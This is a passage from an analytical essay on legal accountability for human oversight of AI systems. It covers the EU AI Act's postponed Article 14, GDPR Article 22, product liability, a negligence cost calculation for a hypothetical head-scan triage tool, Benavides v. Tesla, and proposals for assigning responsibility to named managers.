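No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. Under the amended text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

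Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts medical devices in the August 2028 group, which would normally include the head-scan tool. A lawyer might argue for the earlier date because the list of sensitive uses includes systems that sort emergency patients.

The tool might also not have to comply with the rules for years. A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the hospital is private and the developer makes no such change, the hospital's radiologists might never benefit from Article 14. A developer could even have a reason not to add a display of the scores, if that counted as a significant change.

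The EU also gave the European Commission until August 2027 to identify products for which it will limit some requirements, possibly including Article 14, because other safety laws protect people equally well. And it softened a general duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that deployers of high-risk systems will still have to ensure their overseers are competent.

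### Decisions made solely by a machine

Whether a person took part matters more under an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

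The article covers only decisions made "solely" by machine, so an organisation can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. Under official guidelines from 2018, token involvement is not enough. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on a related problem in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated a score and a bank decided on the loan, so each could say the other was responsible. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Chiodo and colleagues describe the arrangement as trivial monitoring that looked like endpoint action, since the bank's employee considered only the score. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court examined how Uber had dismissed drivers whom its software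 had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

Douer and Meyer's entropy measure can't show a court whether an employee blindly follows the score or carefully checks it and rightly agrees, but a planted-error test would. The bank could add 50 files to the employee's ordinary work, each with documents that plainly contradict the score, such as proof that a recorded debt belonged to someone else. An employee who corrects 40 of them is making decisions, but someone who spends a long time on each file and corrects none is not.

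The head-scan tool is a harder case because a radiologist makes every diagnosis, but nobody reviews the order of the reading list before it takes effect. A patient who waited three hours with a bleed the tool hadn't flagged could argue that the tool alone had decided to leave them in the ordinary queue, and that this affected them as much as being refused a loan would.

### Liability for a developer's choices

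These rules govern how organisations may use a system, while product liability determines when a manufacturer must compensate someone its product has injured. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and an AI developer as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

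A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, so research on how overseers behave is relevant. If tests show that radiologists search less carefully through scans that the AI has not flagged, a developer can hardly argue that it expected the missing flag to have no effect on any radiologist.

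The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose documents, such as the labelling instructions or test reports behind a cut-off, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* highlights a further presumption for cases in which a system's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

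A developer can avoid liability in many cases by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would cover some of the behaviour that nobody chose, but not a miss rate that appeared in the developer's own test results. But missing 16 bleeds in 100 is not automatically a defect, and a court would have to decide what safety patients can expect from a tool that works alongside a radiologist.

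In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), the law professor Charlotte Tschider argues that US law offers few remedies when human choices make an AI product unsafe. People make these choices when they select data and when they design, train, test and tune the product. Contracts limit what developers owe, several organisations separate the developer from the injured person, and the origin of the fault is hard to establish. Tschider proposes focusing liability less on the person in the loop and more on the people outside it who make these choices.

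Several of these obstacles could arise together in the head-scan case. The hospital's contract might cap what it can recover from the developer. The patient never had a contract with the developer and doesn't know that a cut-off exists. To win, the patient would have to show that someone acted unreasonably in setting the cut-off at 1 and that a different cut-off would have prevented the harm. They would have to prove this mostly from documents the developer holds.

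### The price of enough time

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the other party failed to take reasonable care. US courts often assess this with the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, P is the reduction in probability.

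If a radiologist's time costs the hospital $200 an hour, a 30-second early look at each of the month's 773 unflagged scans would take about 6.4 hours and cost about $1,290. If the delay for each of the 16 unflagged bleeds has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is 16 × 0.001 × $500,000, or $8,000 a month.

If the early look finds half the bleeds in time, it avoids $4,000 of this loss, and the hospital is negligent if it doesn't provide the hours. If it finds only a tenth, it avoids $800, and leaving it out is reasonable. The dividing line is at about 16% of bleeds found in time. A hospital could test how many its radiologists would find by planting known bleeds among unflagged scans and giving them 30 seconds per scan.

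The result also depends on the developer, who could have the tool display its scores. Radiologists could then limit the early look to scans that scored between 0.5 and 1. There would be about 144 of these a month, including nine of the 16 missed bleeds.

| Scans that get an early look | Monthly cost | Loss avoided if it finds half the bleeds | Loss avoided if it finds a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 773 unflagged scans | $1,290 | $4,000 | $800 |
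| The 144 that scored between 0.5 and 1 | $240 | $2,250 | $450 |

When the tool displays the scores, the shorter check is worth its cost even on the pessimistic assumption. Htin applies the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is often the developer. If adding the scores cost $50,000 and 100 hospitals used the tool, each hospital's share would be $500, less than half the monthly difference in cost between the two checks.

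Htin argues that B "effectively approaches infinity" when a tool finds patterns no clinician can see, because no amount of effort would let the clinician verify them. This is true of visual checking, but a hospital can take other precautions, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. The problem doesn't arise in the head-scan case, since radiologists working alone found 12 of the 16 bleeds that the tool missed.

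To make the formula easier to apply, Htin proposes specific duties. Deployers would have to design the work around human abilities and train people for the tool's failures, and both deployers and developers would have to monitor the system and report failures. If an AI system caused unexplained harm, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This standard is the weak point, because a developer might be able to document every step of it without testing whether any radiologist could catch the tool's mistakes.

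### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury weighed evidence about a driver who was supposed to supervise a machine. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver's constant attention. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and ran a stop sign in Key Largo at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

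In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs' case concerned design. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes the evidence the judge considered before the trial. Tesla's instructions warned drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without cross traffic, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere. The car judged attention mainly by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and some owners tricked it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off only until they shifted into park and back into drive.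 McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the day of the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts believed that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

The same opinion mentions a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Tesla's defence in court relied on that person's duty to watch the road.

Tesla has a serious argument about causation. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had pointed to three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards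 outside the lane. The groups reply that these were not standard at the time, and that the braking feature might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. They also warn that large awards will discourage companies from adding safety technology at all.

The objection to automatic braking seems stronger than the other two. Tesla already recorded every strikeout, so about once every four days it had evidence that McGee was not supervising the car. A longer lockout would not have needed a new sensor, but it is less certain that it would have changed what he did that evening. Researchers could test lockouts of different lengths on other drivers and measure how often they looked away afterwards, but the results could only estimate the probability that McGee would have acted differently.

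The jury's percentages have to add up to 100 because the court uses them to divide compensation. They don't measure responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense, under which McGee and Tesla could each have a responsibility of 1 if either an attentive driver or a better design would have prevented the crash. The effect of the percentages depends on who is suing. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in most US states, a driver who was 67% at fault and sued for their own injuries would recover nothing. Under the EU's revised directive, a manufacturer whose defect injured a bystander would owe full compensation even if a driver was also at fault, though it could try to recover part of the money from the driver.

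Trial judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs answered in September that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). In November, with the appeal still pending, Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

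If the verdict stands, it will be some evidence against Tschider's pessimism, since a jury made a company pay for its designers' choices. But the plaintiffs had detailed records from the car, and the manufacturer had promoted the system directly to the public. A patient whose bleed was missed would probably have neither advantage.

### Human checks that protect a bad system

Ben Green, who researches government use of algorithms, thinks that requiring a human check can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and if the decision is wrong, the agency and the vendor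 can blame the official.

Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. This comes close to requiring the tests that Article 14 leaves out. Before using the tool to sort patients' scans, the hospital would have to run a trial and publish how many of the tool's misses radiologists caught. One approval wouldn't be enough, though, because overseers' skills and the tool's accuracy can both decline later.

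Chiodo and colleagues share Green's concern and illustrate it with the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The alarm system detected the fire, but its message did not give the exact location, and the employee on duty was on his third day in the job. By design, the alarm did not alert the fire brigade, so a guard had to climb to the attic and confirm the fire first. That would have taken six minutes, but he went to the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the brigade. An investigator could attribute the delay to human error, even though the people who designed the procedure had made the response depend on a new employee and a guard's climb to the attic.

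Chiodo and colleagues recommend that designers state which type of human involvement they intend, fit the person into the process from the start, and expect no more of that person than they can do. They also want active protection against making the overseer a moral crumple zone. They would be reluctant to see a court hold an overseer solely liable unless the overseer was malicious or seriously negligent.

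Their main example of scapegoating is the Tempe crash, after which only the operator faced criminal charges. They add that civil liability fell on the operator too, but Htin notes that Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. Uber therefore faced some consequences, although a settlement doesn't publicly establish what the company did wrong.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British asbestos law for cases where nobody can tell whose contribution caused the harm. Some workers developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and doctors could not tell which employer was responsible. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable for a share of the damages proportional to the exposure it had caused.

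The comparison has two problems. Parliament reversed the proportional rule for this cancer within months, letting a victim recover full damages from any one of the employers. Asbestos exposure also has a natural unit, such as years of work, but a developer's cut-off and a radiologist's hurried reading have none. Cognitive engineering can't supply one either, because the entropy measure leaves out designers, and the degrees of responsibility under the pivotality rule can add up to more than 1.

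### Do explanations and clear responsibility conflict?

Chiodo and colleagues claim that explaining an AI system conflicts with assigning responsibility for it. If the trade-off were as unavoidable as they say, no one could comply with a law that required both.

Their own argument instead supports the conclusion that as a person's influence on the outcome grows, it becomes harder both to explain what they contributed and to assign responsibility for mistakes. When a person and a machine exchange many questions and answers, each influences the other, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Both tasks are easier when the person makes one decision at the end.

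Even that conflict may be smaller than it looks. Suppose the head-scan tool asked the radiologist ten yes-or-no questions about an image and kept a log. An investigator could rerun the tool with the last answer changed and see exactly what difference it made. Changing the first answer is harder, because the tool might then have asked nine other questions, and the log wouldn't contain the radiologist's answers to them. There could be up to 512 possible sets of answers, which an investigator could narrow by putting the new questions to several other radiologists.

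Responsibility can also be unclear when the human's role is simple. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber operator's role in the Tempe crash as trivial monitoring, the type with the least human involvement. Although investigators could explain the last six seconds before the crash in detail, people still disagree about how much of the responsibility was hers.

Researchers could test the claim by planting faults in two versions of a system, one with a single human decision at the end and one with repeated exchanges, and giving investigators the complete logs. If investigators found the source of the fault equally often in both, good records would have removed most of the supposed conflict.

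### The case for a named person

There are good reasons for the law not to hold only organisations liable, even if overseers often lack real control. Spreading responsibility across everyone who worked on a system can leave an injured person with nobody who will answer their questions. The GDPR's right to human intervention is also useless unless a particular person can reconsider the decision.

Personal responsibility can also affect behaviour before anything goes wrong. McGee ignored warnings for three months. If drivers knew that only the manufacturer would pay damages, some would have even less reason to watch the road. The evidence that accountability improves oversight is mixed, which is a reason to choose the duty carefully rather than abolish it.

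The person operating a system is often the wrong one to hold responsible. British banking law offers another model. Since 2016, banks have had to assign areas of their business to named senior managers. If a bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager, but only if the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. These managers usually control budgets and staff, so they have some power to prevent the problems they answer for.

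A hospital could do the same by naming the manager who accepted the tool's cut-off. The manager would have to show what they knew about missed bleeds, how much time they gave radiologists to check unflagged scans, and what they did when someone asked for a change. The arrangement would fail if the hospital named the safety officer instead while managers kept making the decisions. If the officer had asked three times for a lower cut-off and the managers had refused each time, this would show that the managers controlled the cut-off, and they should have to explain their refusals.
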